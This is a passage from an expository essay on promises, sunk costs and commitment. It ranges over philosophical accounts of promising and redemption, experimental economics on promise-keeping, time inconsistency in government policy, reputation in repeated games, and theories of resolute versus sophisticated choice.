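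Act-consequentialists can reasonably reply that no real promisor can measure consequences that finely, and that someone who breaks her word whenever she sees a small gain will often be mistaken, especially if the gain is hers. Bass notes that a theory of what makes acts right need not be a procedure for making decisions. If people get better results by keeping their promises without calculating, an act-consequentialist can urge them not to calculate. That would also explain why Ross's case troubles us. We are applying a sensible habit of keeping promises to an artificial case in which someone has told us the exact totals.

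But the habit doesn't make the promise itself a reason. If the day's travel is the only thing at stake, an act-consequentialist must say that the niece is wrong to go to the hill, even if her unwillingness to break promises is a trait she ought to have. The uncle's wish may still matter after his death, but that doesn't make the promise a reason either, because the wish would matter just as much if she had promised nothing.

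Some consequentialists might count a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself, so that one extra unit of good would not make up for it. But if broken promises are bad whoever breaks them, the niece should break hers whenever this would stop two strangers from breaking theirs. She could avoid this conclusion by giving special weight to her own promises, but then her past action would again affect what she should do, which the act-consequentialist set out to deny.

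In a comment on Weatherson (2004), a blog post also called *Sunk Costs*, the economist John Quiggin suggested that arguments about whether to attend to sunk costs correspond almost one to one with arguments about consequentialism. Weatherson doubted this, replying that many opponents of consequentialism recommend choosing a course of action and sticking to it, but few recommend treating sunk costs as reasons at the later stages. Scanlon, Raz and Rawls fit his description, since they would all tell the niece to go to the hill, but nothing in their accounts of promising rules out the couple turning back.

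### Promises in the laboratory

Economists have studied whether people care about promises as such or only about how breaking one would affect the promisee. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of people play a game in which one player decides whether to trust the other. A trusted player can either take 14 dollars and leave her partner nothing, or take 10 dollars and have a die rolled, which gives her partner 12 dollars with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A partner who gets nothing therefore can't be sure that she betrayed him.

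In one version, the player who might be trusted could first send a message, and many promised to roll. Players rolled more often when they could send messages. They also thought that their partners expected them to roll, and those who thought so most strongly were the most likely to do it. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that the evidence fits guilt aversion, people's dislike of falling short of what they think others expect. On this explanation, a promise motivates the person who made it only by raising the promisee's expectations.

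But the causation could also run the other way. A player who means to keep her promise for its own sake may assume that her partner can predict this. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching some partners after they had made their promises. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before either member knew who would later decide how to divide the money. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier game, but in euros. About 79 per cent of the students promised to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new recipient. He told the deciders about the switch and let them read the new recipient's earlier chat, but he told the recipients nothing. Recipients who had been promised a roll therefore expected the same amount whether or not their partner had been switched.

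Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they kept their partner, but only 54 per cent of the time when they were switched to a new recipient who had received someone else's promise. Their beliefs about what the recipient expected hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.80 with the original partner and 0.76 with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. If deciders had cared only about expectations, the switch should have made no difference to how often they rolled.

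When a decider who had promised was switched to a recipient who had been promised nothing, she thought the recipient expected much less (0.62), yet she still rolled 52 per cent of the time. Among deciders with new partners, behaviour barely changed even though these beliefs varied a good deal. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own promises.

The students made 768 decisions, but Vanberg's main tests compare the averages of only six sessions, because students in the same session influence one another. The difference between 73 and 54 per cent is still significant. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game under a double-blind procedure, which hides who made which choice, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. This makes it less likely that people in such games keep their word to impress the experimenter.

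Expectations may still matter once someone has promised. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer, in *Promises and Expectations* (2017), varied what promisors thought the promisees expected, and found that promisors were more likely to keep their promises when they thought the promisee was counting on them. This is compatible with Vanberg's result, because people may feel little duty to meet expectations that someone else created and a stronger duty to meet those they created themselves, which is roughly Scanlon's principle.

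Vanberg's experiment makes it less plausible that people keep promises only because they have the promisee's disappointment in mind. But none of this settles whether the niece should go to the hill. People's willingness to give up 4 euros for a promise doesn't prove that the promise was a good reason to do so, just as Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires didn't prove that a sunk cost was a good reason to act.

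### Redeeming past efforts

Some philosophers think that past efforts can also give people reasons to act, even without a promise. Kelly (2004), in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, argues that although nobody can change what happened, a present act can change whether it was in vain. His main idea, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), is that if others have worked hard on something valuable and can't finish it themselves, you can keep their efforts from having been in vain by finishing it. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts.

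According to a detailed summary, *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020), Kelly asks us to imagine someone who knows every consequence of her options. She doesn't need the past to predict the future, but she still needs it to know which of her acts would redeem past efforts. If she cares about redeeming those efforts out of respect for the people who made them, she might reasonably finish their project even though another option would lead to a slightly better future.

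Kelly then poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that people often honour sunk costs and that doing so is always irrational. If honouring sunk costs means being more inclined to continue because of past investment, it includes redeeming other people's efforts, which can be rational. If the definition excludes people who independently want to see a project finished, many famous examples no longer qualify. For example, those who argued that the United States should stay in Vietnam because of the soldiers it had lost may have wanted those deaths not to be in vain. One can say that they were terribly wrong to put this ahead of the lives of the soldiers who would die next, but that is a criticism of what they valued.

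Weatherson thought that Kelly needed a fuller theory of which past acts deserve redemption. The Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark, a hitter with a $5 million salary, long after he had stopped hitting, and nobody should want to redeem that decision. Kelly's defence, as the 2020 summary presents it, is that no particular preference is irrational in itself. But then the couple in the car could say they prefer to redeem their deposit, and Bass's problem about assets would return.

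Kauppinen tries to supply the missing theory. On his definition, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. He agrees that it is irrational to be influenced by sunk costs, but he thinks some past investments aren't sunk. Later events can change what an earlier event was. In 1618 nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on the next thirty years. Similarly, how good your past efforts were for you depends partly on what comes of them. It is better for you if they contribute to a worthwhile aim, and the more effort and skill you put in, the more success or failure matters. Buying a concert ticket takes so little effort that using the ticket adds almost nothing to the value of that effort.

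Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who nearly destroyed himself with alcohol in his twenties. Jerry can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps inner-city youth, many of whom have problems with drugs or drink. He would do equal good and be equally happy in either job. Kauppinen thinks Jerry still has some reason to choose the youth charity, because he would be using what he learned from those bad years.

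Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, adapts the case. In Liu's version, the years of drinking count for −50 in the man's life, a job with a prestigious law firm for 50, and a job with the charity for 30. With the law firm, his total is 0. If the charity job fully redeemed the bad years, they would no longer count against his life as a whole, and his total would be 30. So he could be better off in a job that is worse in itself. If the charity job redeemed those years only partly, it would have to remove more than 40 per cent of their weight before he should prefer it. Liu also requires the right kind of connection between the bad event and the good one, such as a lesson learned from the failure. Meeting a partner in the café where you worked while your music career failed would not redeem that failure.

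Bass has a related idea about works of art. If a composer finishes a symphony she has partly written, the chords she wrote six weeks ago become the opening of a symphony rather than of something unfinished. He thinks this can decide the matter when her other reasons for and against finishing are nearly equal. He finds the same pattern in friendships and careers, whose parts are worth more as parts of a whole.

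Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, applies Kelly's claim to Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and child for a lover. If the new relationship fails, she will have given them up for nothing, which may give her a reason to try to save it. Story also describes a general who may sacrifice one soldier, but no more, to rescue two hostages. One soldier dies in a failed attempt, and ethicists disagree about whether the general may order a second rescue that is certain to succeed but will kill another soldier. Some say he may, because only future losses matter, while others say he has already sacrificed the one soldier he was allowed to. On the second view, the past loss is a reason to stop, unlike in Anna's case.

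Kelly and Kauppinen have a better case for finishing projects than for keeping promises. By finishing the symphony, the composer makes her own past work worth more. But if all you have done is promise to take in your neighbour's mail, and he has done nothing in return, there is no past effort to redeem. He still has grounds to complain if you leave the mail.

Even when the promisee has put in effort, making that effort worthwhile isn't the same as keeping the promise. In Hume's story, suppose the late farmer spends a day bringing in his neighbour's corn, and the neighbour then breaks his promise to help in return. The day's work wasn't wasted, since it saved a harvest. The neighbour could make it more valuable by giving the corn to hungry families, but he would still owe the late farmer a day in his field.

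## What agents lose when others expect them to renege

Someone who thinks that only future consequences give her reasons to act can still lose a great deal by being known to break commitments. Other people often have to act first, and what they do depends on what they expect her to do afterwards. Hume's two farmers lost their harvests this way. Economists have studied the problem mainly in governments, which make many promises and can usually change the law later.

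A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when someone adopts it, but she would later prefer to drop it rather than carry it out. In the 1950s Robert Strotz described how this happens to people whose tastes change. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that it can also happen to a government whose goals never change, even if it wants only what is best for its citizens and knows exactly what its policies will do.

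### A levy on capital

Suppose each citizen has 100 in savings, which she can store or invest in a factory that will return 130. The government needs 60 from each citizen and can raise it through a levy on factories or a tax on wages. A wage tax discourages work, so it does some harm beyond the money it takes. The government promises a levy of only 10 and plans to raise the other 50 from wages. An investor expects to keep 120 after the levy, compared with 100 if she stores her savings, so everyone invests.

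Once the factories exist, a levy on them can no longer discourage anyone from building them, but a wage tax would still discourage work. The government's best option is then to raise the whole 60 from the factories, leaving each investor with 70. The same people pay both taxes, so each pays 60 either way, and the surprise levy avoids the harm of the wage tax.

But the citizens can work this out in advance. They expect 70 from investing and 100 from storing, so nobody invests and the levy raises nothing. The government has to take all 60 from wages, and everyone has given up the 30 that a factory would have earned.

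Fischer (1980) built a simple model of this problem in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, and Chari (1988) analyses a version of it in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*. In Chari's version, a government that can bind itself sets the highest tax on capital at which people are still willing to save. In the example above, that would be a levy of 30, which leaves an investor with the same amount she would have had from storing. A government that can't bind itself will tax away all the capital it finds, whatever it announced beforehand, so people save nothing.

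Fischer's "dissembling" government would make all its citizens better off if it could fool them all, but rational people can't be fooled, as Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*. She also points out that the citizens' interests are less aligned than they seem, since each gains when the others invest and pay the levy but would rather keep her own savings out of the government's reach.

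A 2002 proposal in Colombia had the same structure. To pay for putting down a rebellion, the government proposed a 1.2 per cent tax on the capital of people and businesses with more than about 60,000 dollars, and said it would levy the tax only once. A tax that really is levied once, on wealth people already have, doesn't discourage them from saving more. A 2014 Econlib post takes the Colombian example from a public finance textbook and quotes a newspaper report that officials were by then proposing annual wealth tax rates of up to 2.25 per cent. The post treats this as a broken promise, although a wealth tax twelve years later could also be a response to new circumstances.

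### The best choice at each date and the best plan

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the policymaker will make later choices the same way. Someone who decides everything afresh would choose like this. Kydland and Prescott used a two-period case to show why it can go wrong.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the welfare that results from all four. The public looks ahead, so its first decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂). Its second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂). By the second period x₁ is fixed, and the government adjusts p₂ until a further small change would do no good:

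∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would use a longer condition:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the public's earlier decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on welfare. For the levy, it represents the investment that people hold back because they expect a heavy tax. In the second period the government leaves this term out, which is right if it wants only the best result from then on, since people have already invested or not. The two conditions agree only when the term is zero, either because people don't react to the policy they expect or because their reaction doesn't affect welfare.

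A government can choose in this way even if it considers the entire future. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of anything that would induce later policymakers to count the effect of their policy on decisions people made earlier.

Kydland and Prescott's paper appeared during an energy crisis, when some people were proposing to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters argued that the tax couldn't affect past decisions, which applied the reasoning behind the sunk cost rule to someone else's investment. Kydland and Prescott agreed that the tax couldn't affect wells that already existed. But they suspected that oil companies were holding back from new wells because they expected price controls, and a fear of further expropriation would have the same effect.

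Time inconsistency also undermines threats. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, dams to protect them are worth building. The government can announce that it won't build any dams, but people who expect it to change its mind will build houses anyway, and it will then build the dams. The lecture slides *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* give a similar example in which a son doesn't get a job because he knows his parents will pay for his education whether he works or not.

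If policymakers chose afresh once someone had invented a drug, the efficient policy would be to let every company copy it. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone proposes this, because inventors would so obviously stop inventing. People instead ask how long a patent should last, which is a question about the rule rather than any one invention.

The case that influenced governments most was inflation. In the model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes, unemployment falls below its normal rate only if inflation turns out higher than people expected when they agreed their wages. Suppose the normal rate is 5 per cent, the government would like 4, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants to minimise the loss

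½(u − 4)² + ¼π²,

where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in per cent. If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, the loss is ½. But once they have agreed their wages, the government could cut the loss to 1/6 by creating inflation of two thirds of a per cent. People foresee this and ask for higher wages, which makes still more inflation attractive. The process stops at 2 per cent, the only rate that people can expect and that the government will then want to choose. Unemployment is still 5 per cent, and the loss has risen to 1½.

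As one remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she gives inflation four times as much weight in the example above, people will expect inflation of only half a per cent, and the public's loss will fall to about 0.56. This is a precommitment because the government secures a better later choice by giving that choice to someone with different preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this line of research.

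### Holding up a supplier

Private firms face the same difficulty when one of them must invest to serve a single customer. Suppose a buyer wants a part worth 100 to him. To make it, the supplier needs a special tool that costs 40 and has no other use. She has no other costs. They agree on a price of 60, so if both keep the agreement, she gains 20 and he gains 40.

After she has built the tool, the buyer tells her that he will pay only 30. She has spent the 40 either way, so she loses all of it if she refuses and only 10 if she accepts. A supplier who ignores sunk costs will therefore accept, and she is right to if this is his last offer and she has no other way to make him pay more. The buyer ends up with 70 instead of 40.

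A supplier who expects this never builds the tool. She and the buyer both get nothing, although the part was worth 60 more than it would have cost. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In practice the supplier has some bargaining power too, because the buyer wants the part. Suppose that, whatever they agreed beforehand, they end up splitting its value of 100 evenly. She would get 50, which still covers a tool that costs 40. But if the tool cost 55, she would expect to lose 5 and wouldn't build it, even though the part is worth 45 more than the tool costs. So the problem can arise even when the buyer isn't ruthless, as long as the two sides bargain after the investment and ignore what she spent when they set the price.

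An enforceable contract solves the problem if a court can tell whether the supplier delivered what she promised. Such a contract is harder to write for a part that nobody has designed yet. The buyer could pay for the tool in advance, but then his 40 would be sunk and the supplier could demand 90 for the part. To prevent that, he would need to own the tool so that he could take it to another supplier.

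### When reputation is enough

A buyer who will need more parts next year has a reason to pay the agreed price this year. That reason is stronger the more he stands to gain from future dealings and the more he cares about the future.

Suppose two people help each other once in every round. Each gains b from being helped and loses c by helping, where b is greater than c, so a round in which both help is worth b − c to each of them. If either fails to help, they never cooperate again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of one unit received in the next round. If δ is 0.9, 10 units in the next round are worth 9 now.

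One of them has just received her help and must decide whether to return it. Helping costs her c now and preserves all the later rounds, which are worth

δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = δ(b − c)/(1 − δ).

She should help if c is no greater than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c − δc ≤ δb − δc, and after cancelling δc we get c ≤ δb, or

δ ≥ c/b.

Hume's farmers gain 10 from being helped and lose 3 by helping, so the threshold discount factor is 0.3. A farmer at exactly that threshold values all the future harvests together at 0.3 × 7/0.7 = 3, the same amount as the loss from helping today. A farmer with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 63, far more than that loss.

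A government can protect its reputation in the same way. In Chari's model, if there is no final period, citizens may expect moderate taxes as long as the government has always kept them moderate, and confiscation forever after if it deviates even once. The government may then prefer to keep taxes moderate. Game theorists call such responses trigger strategies. Chari is wary of relying on them, because people's expectations would have to change drastically after even a small deviation. And if the government has never deviated, it can't use past data to find out how people would react to a change in policy.

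### Where reputation runs out

Reputation gives people a reason to keep a promise only if they expect to deal with each other again. If the two farmers both know that the tenth harvest is their last, neither will return help in the tenth round. That leaves a farmer with nothing to lose by breaking his word in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chari finds the same in the tax model, where a known final period leaves the government with only the policies it would have chosen without any reputation.

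This unravelling depends on knowing when the end will come. If there is always some chance of another round, that chance multiplies the discount factor. Suppose a farmer discounts the next harvest by 0.9 but thinks there is only a one in four chance that his neighbour will still be there. His effective discount factor is 0.225, which is below 0.3, so he stays at home. Anyone who is selling up or passing through is in a similar position.

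Secrecy weakens reputation as well. If others discover a breach with probability q, the person who breaks her word saves c for certain and loses the future only with probability q. The condition becomes

δ ≥ c/[c + q(b − c)].

When every breach is discovered, the threshold is again c/b, which is 0.3 for the farmers. When only one in ten is discovered, their threshold rises to about 0.81. If nobody will ever find out, as with the niece's promise to her uncle, no amount of patience is enough.

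Poor observation can also hurt people who keep their promises. Stokey describes a central bank that has promised low inflation and must choose between controlling the growth of the money supply and fixing the exchange rate. The public can see the exchange rate, but it has to infer how the bank managed the money supply from later inflation, which also depends on luck. To deter cheating, the public has to lose confidence whenever inflation goes above some threshold, and sooner or later this will happen even to an honest bank. In work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe that Stokey builds on, a bank that can commit picks whichever method controls inflation more closely, but a bank that can't commit prefers to fix the exchange rate even when that controls inflation somewhat less well, because everyone can see whether the bank has kept its word.

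Reputation can also fail because some governments are impatient, and this can hurt patient ones too. In another of Stokey's models, far-sighted and short-sighted governments take office at random. Because the public fears getting a short-sighted government, a far-sighted one must distort its policies to compensate. If short-sighted governments are common enough, a simple fixed rule may be better, since it restrains them a lot and far-sighted ones only a little. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay, although this makes it harder to respond to surprises.

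In *Loose Commitment*, Debortoli and Nunes calculated the best tax policy for governments that keep earlier promises only with some probability. When they lowered that probability from 1 to 0.75, most of the variables in their model moved substantially towards their values under no commitment. When a government broke its promises, it mainly raised the tax on capital.

### Carrying a promise as part of the situation

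Economists usually solve a long planning problem one step at a time, using a state variable to summarize everything about the past that matters for the next decision. For the half-built bridge, it would be the amount of work left. If the only state variables are physical ones like this, a planner who solves each step afresh will break her promises, because her description of the situation doesn't include them. Economists therefore add the promise as another state variable.

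In long-term contracts, a single number can summarize the relevant history. QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard* credits Spear and Srivastava (1987) with the idea that, for a worker whose effort nobody can observe, the value the worker has been promised from now on is a sufficient state variable. This value already reflects whatever in past years should affect the worker's future, so there is no need to remember each year separately.

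The idea is easier to see without the hidden effort. Suppose an employer has promised a worker a total value of v from this year onwards. Each year the worker produces y. The employer chooses a wage w and a value v′ to promise from next year onwards. Let u(w) be the value of the wage to the worker, β the discount factor, and P(v) the most profit the employer can make while keeping a promise of v. Then

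P(v) = max over w and v′ of {y − w + βP(v′)}

subject to

u(w) + βv′ = v.

The second line is the promise-keeping constraint. The employer can choose how to pay what he owes, but this year's wage and the promise he carries forward must together be worth v. If v is 100 and β is 0.9, he might give the worker a wage worth 28 and promise 80 from next year, because 28 + 0.9 × 80 = 100. Next year he faces the same problem with v equal to 80.

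Now suppose that next year he re-optimises, choosing the contract that is best for him from then on. He then chooses w and v′ without the second line, so he picks whichever v gives him the most profit instead of the 80 he promised. Removing a constraint can't make the best available result worse, so starting afresh will always look at least as good to him at the time. But if the worker had foreseen this, the promise of 80 would have been worthless to her, and he would have had to provide the whole 100 in the first year's wage or do without her.

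The capital levy fits the same pattern. The government has promised investors 120, so in the second period it sets the levy t at 10 to satisfy the constraint 130 − t = 120. If it drops the constraint, it sets t at 60. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, divide such problems into an inner part, in which the policymaker takes promises as given, and an outer part, in which she chooses what to promise. The inner part is time consistent, so all of the inconsistency comes from choosing the promises again. Debortoli and Nunes treat every re-optimisation as a default on past promises, whether the same government does it or a new one.

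Like the loan from Anna, the promised value v is a past fact that doesn't cancel out when the employer compares options. But the equations show only what keeping the promise would involve, not why an employer who could safely ignore the constraint should respect it.

### Promises nobody made

Promises can be valuable even when a policymaker isn't tempted to create surprise inflation. Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?*, considers a central bank that only wants to keep inflation and output close to their normal levels. A shock raises firms' costs for a single period. A bank that makes a new decision each time accepts a burst of inflation and a dip in output, and both return to normal as soon as the shock passes.

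The bank can do better by promising to hold output slightly below normal for several quarters after the shock is over, so that prices come back down. Firms that expect lower prices later will raise theirs by less today. In Woodford's calculation this reduces the expected loss from 84 to 65. But once the shock is over, firms have already limited their price increases. To keep its promise, the bank must then prolong a mild slump from which it has nothing more to gain. Woodford concludes that the best policy generally depends on past events even when they no longer affect what is technically achievable.

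The first period remains a puzzle, because a bank that draws up the best plan today has no earlier promises to keep. It therefore takes advantage of what people already expect and promises to behave better later. In a model that Brendon and Ellison use, the best plan starts with inflation and output above their long-run levels and lets both fall gradually to zero. If the bank made a new plan in any later year, it would start over and raise both again. Lars Svensson asked what was so special about "date zero", when the original plan is made.

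Woodford's answer was the timeless perspective. From the start, the bank should follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to if it had made its plan long ago, allowing for the shocks that have occurred since. It should do this even though it never made that commitment. In Brendon and Ellison's model, it would go straight to zero inflation.

Economists disagree about how well timeless policies work. *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* reports that the timeless policy did at least as well on average as deciding afresh in every case examined. But according to *Precommitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty* (2001), more than one policy can be timelessly optimal, and these policies aren't necessarily better than the time-consistent one. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective*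 says that other timeless policies may do better than Woodford's.

This can happen in Brendon and Ellison's model, where a slightly higher constant rate of inflation goes with permanently slightly higher output, and output at zero inflation is below the level the bank wants. A little inflation does almost no harm and the extra output is worth having, so a bank that had to pick one inflation rate and keep it would choose one slightly above zero.

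## Whether it is rational to carry out a plan that no longer looks best

Once Hume's early farmer has had his neighbour's help, he ends up with 10 if he stays at home and 7 if he helps in return, because he has already received the reward for being trustworthy. The reasons for making a commitment often no longer apply when the agent has to keep it. So even if an agent benefits from being committed, keeping the commitment may not be rational.

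### Three ways through a decision tree

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines a modern Ulysses walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. His friends are drinking inside, his wife has dinner waiting, and he expects to change his mind once his friends call to him. We can turn this into a decision tree by supposing he would enjoy a single drink. Outside the bar, he chooses whether to walk on or go in. If he goes in, he later chooses whether to leave after one drink or stay until closing time.

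| Outcome | Value to him outside the bar | Value to him once inside |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight home | 5 | 3 |
| Has one drink, then goes home | 8 | 6 |
| Stays until closing time | 2 | 9 |

A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now, without considering whether he will carry it out. He goes in for one drink but stays, because once inside he values staying at 9 and leaving at 6. By the values he had outside, he gets 2. A sophisticated chooser predicts that he would stay, so he values going in at 2 and walks home for 5. A resolute chooser goes in, has one drink and leaves because that was his plan, and he gets 8.

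The sophisticated chooser could do better by precommitting. If he paid a taxi driver to fetch him after one drink, at a cost of 1, he would get 7. The resolute chooser stops after one drink without needing the taxi, so he gets 8.

Hume's farmer faces a similar decision tree, although his preferences never change. A sophisticated farmer knows that he would stay at home and can't honestly say otherwise, so he harvests alone and gets 0, while a resolute farmer gets 7. Governments face the same problem with the capital levy.

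Experiments differ on which kind of chooser is most common. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most participants were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, classed most of their participants as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive. Many people seem to be resolute, but they could still be making a mistake.

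### Separability

The case against resolute choice rests on separability, the assumption that an agent should make each choice in a sequence as if the sequence began there. Someone teleported into the bar with Ulysses's present preferences would stay until closing time, so by this assumption Ulysses should stay too. How he got there and what he passed up on the way matter only if they affect what happens from now on.

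The fresh-start test applies separability directly, but the strict sunk cost rule assumes much less. Suppose the bar charges an entrance fee. Like the resort deposit, the fee is the same whether Ulysses leaves or stays, so it cancels when he compares the two. A resolute chooser can agree with that. He keeps to his plan and leaves after one drink without trying to get his money's worth, whereas someone who honours sunk costs might abandon the plan and stay because he has paid to get in.

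It is only the stretched rule, that the past as such doesn't matter, that presupposes separability. The strict rule stops Ulysses from counting his entrance fee, but it takes separability to stop him from giving any weight to his plan. (One could keep separability by describing the outcomes more fully, so that leaving as planned is worth more than just leaving. But then it no longer rules out anything a resolute chooser wants to do.)

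The philosopher Edward McClennen argued against separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), largely by pointing out that agents who accept it can end up worse off. Ulysses prefers one drink to going straight home both outside the bar (by 8 to 5) and inside it (by 6 to 3). Yet if he accepts separability and foresees the consequences, he goes straight home, which is worse by both sets of values. McClennen thought that rational agents could avoid this loss by coordinating their choices over time, much as two people can cooperate to get a result that both prefer.

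A defender of separability can answer that Ulysses, once inside, is choosing between 6 and 9, not between one drink and going straight home. The defender is right about Ulysses's options but assumes that he should judge his choice only by comparing the options still open to him, which McClennen denies.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, questioned the same assumption while defending people whose attitudes to risk don't fit expected utility theory. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of five million, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning multiplied by 11 per cent.

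Suppose someone with these preferences has an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing and an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose between the sure million and the gamble. In advance she plans to gamble, because she prefers a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If she reaches the choice and considers it afresh, she prefers the sure million. Critics concluded that people like her can't keep to their own plans, and that others could exploit them.

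Machina replied that the critics had assumed she would ignore the 89 per cent chance of nothing once it had passed. If she cares about the risks in the whole lottery, a risk she has already run can still matter to her, and then she has no reason to abandon her plan. Critics who insist that she ignore the branches not taken are assuming a version of the separability she rejects.

Machina also used the example of a mother with one treat and two children, which Verbeek traces to Peter Diamond. In Verbeek's version, she doesn't mind whether Peter or Jane gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them, because that is fairer. She decides on heads for Peter and tails for Jane, and the coin lands tails. By separability, she now faces the same choice she began with, so she should still prefer to toss a coin. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so neither child will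 ever get the treat. A sensible mother gives it to Jane because Peter has had his chance, even though that chance lies on a branch that is now closed.

One reply is that the tree leaves something out. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* argues that when branches not taken seem to matter, a confounding factor explains why, such as an outside commitment or a hidden choice. This fits the mother's case well, because Jane now has a fair claim to the treat. The lottery is harder to judge, since nobody has a claim on the player and it isn't obvious why a danger that has passed should make her turn down a sure million.

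Still, the player may not be harming herself. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability (2018)* challenges the argument that people like her end up badly off by their own standards. If she values how risky the whole lottery is for its own sake, the money she wins doesn't measure how well she has done. If she cares about risk only for what it may bring her, she can avoid the damaging choices without adopting preferences that satisfy separability.

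### Gauthier's test

The philosopher David Gauthier also rejected separability, but he didn't think that agents should carry out every plan that was worth adopting. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells Hume's story of two farmers. The farmer whose crop ripens first will sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, where his reputation will not matter. He is a poor liar, so his neighbour will help him only if he sincerely says that he will return the help.

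The farmer can't sincerely give this assurance if he believes he will have good reason not to honour it. He could give a sincere assurance today and break it in a fortnight, but he can't choose both now as a single plan. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it makes available and those it leads to.

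Some assurances are foolish, however. Suppose a woman promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important job interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the acquaintance, Gauthier thinks it would be irrational for the woman to go, leaving morality aside. He compares how well she can now expect to do by keeping the promise with how well she would have done if she had never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best from now on.

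The farmer passes the test, because he gets 7 by helping and would have had 0 if he had given no assurance. A buyer also passes if he offers 100 dollars for something worth more than that to him and then learns that the seller would have taken 50. He could have offered less, but he is still better off paying the 100 than if he had offered nothing. If he felt free to withdraw any offer that turned out to be too generous, sellers who knew this wouldn't deal with him.

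The conclusion is different for threats. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share a lane and its upkeep, and one of them proposes to stop helping. The other threatens to let the lane decay if he does. Suppose a usable lane is worth 10 to each of them and costs 6 to maintain. When they share the work, each gets 7. If the threat fails, the farmer who made it can maintain the lane alone and get 4, or carry out the threat and get 0. He shouldn't carry it out, because that would leave him with less than the 4 he would have had if he had never made the threat.

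An assurance differs from a threat because the agent has to act on it after it has worked, not after it has failed. The neighbour's help has already made the early farmer better off by the time he must return it. The farmer in the lane has gained nothing from his threat, and carrying it out would only add a loss. So a rational agent who passes Gauthier's test can give many sincere assurances but, it seems, can't sincerely threaten.

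The test also causes problems for assurances that involve risk. In another of Gauthier's examples, there is a 0.8 chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 chance that it will be worth 0. He gets 5 if neither helps. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so the assurance is worth giving. But if he is unlucky, honouring it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so under the test he should not honour it. He could offer to return the help only if he is lucky. But his neighbour would get 10 if he returns it and 0 if he doesn't, so the offer would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets by refusing.

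Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to a general policy. A farmer who makes ten such exchanges can expect about 64 in total, against 50 if he makes none. On an unlucky occasion he can honour his assurance and still be better off than if he had never adopted the policy. A firm may likewise take a loss to retaliate against a price cut if its policy of retaliating has been profitable overall. But no policy can justify a threat if carrying it out would lose more than the policy could ever gain. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out failed deterrent threats as rational, and he now withdrew that defence.

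The farmer can't undo his assurance, so it may be unclear why he should compare helping with never having given it. Gauthier acknowledges that this alternative may no longer be open. On his view, the comparison shows whether the whole course of action has served the agent's aim, which matters only if she should judge her choice as part of that course.

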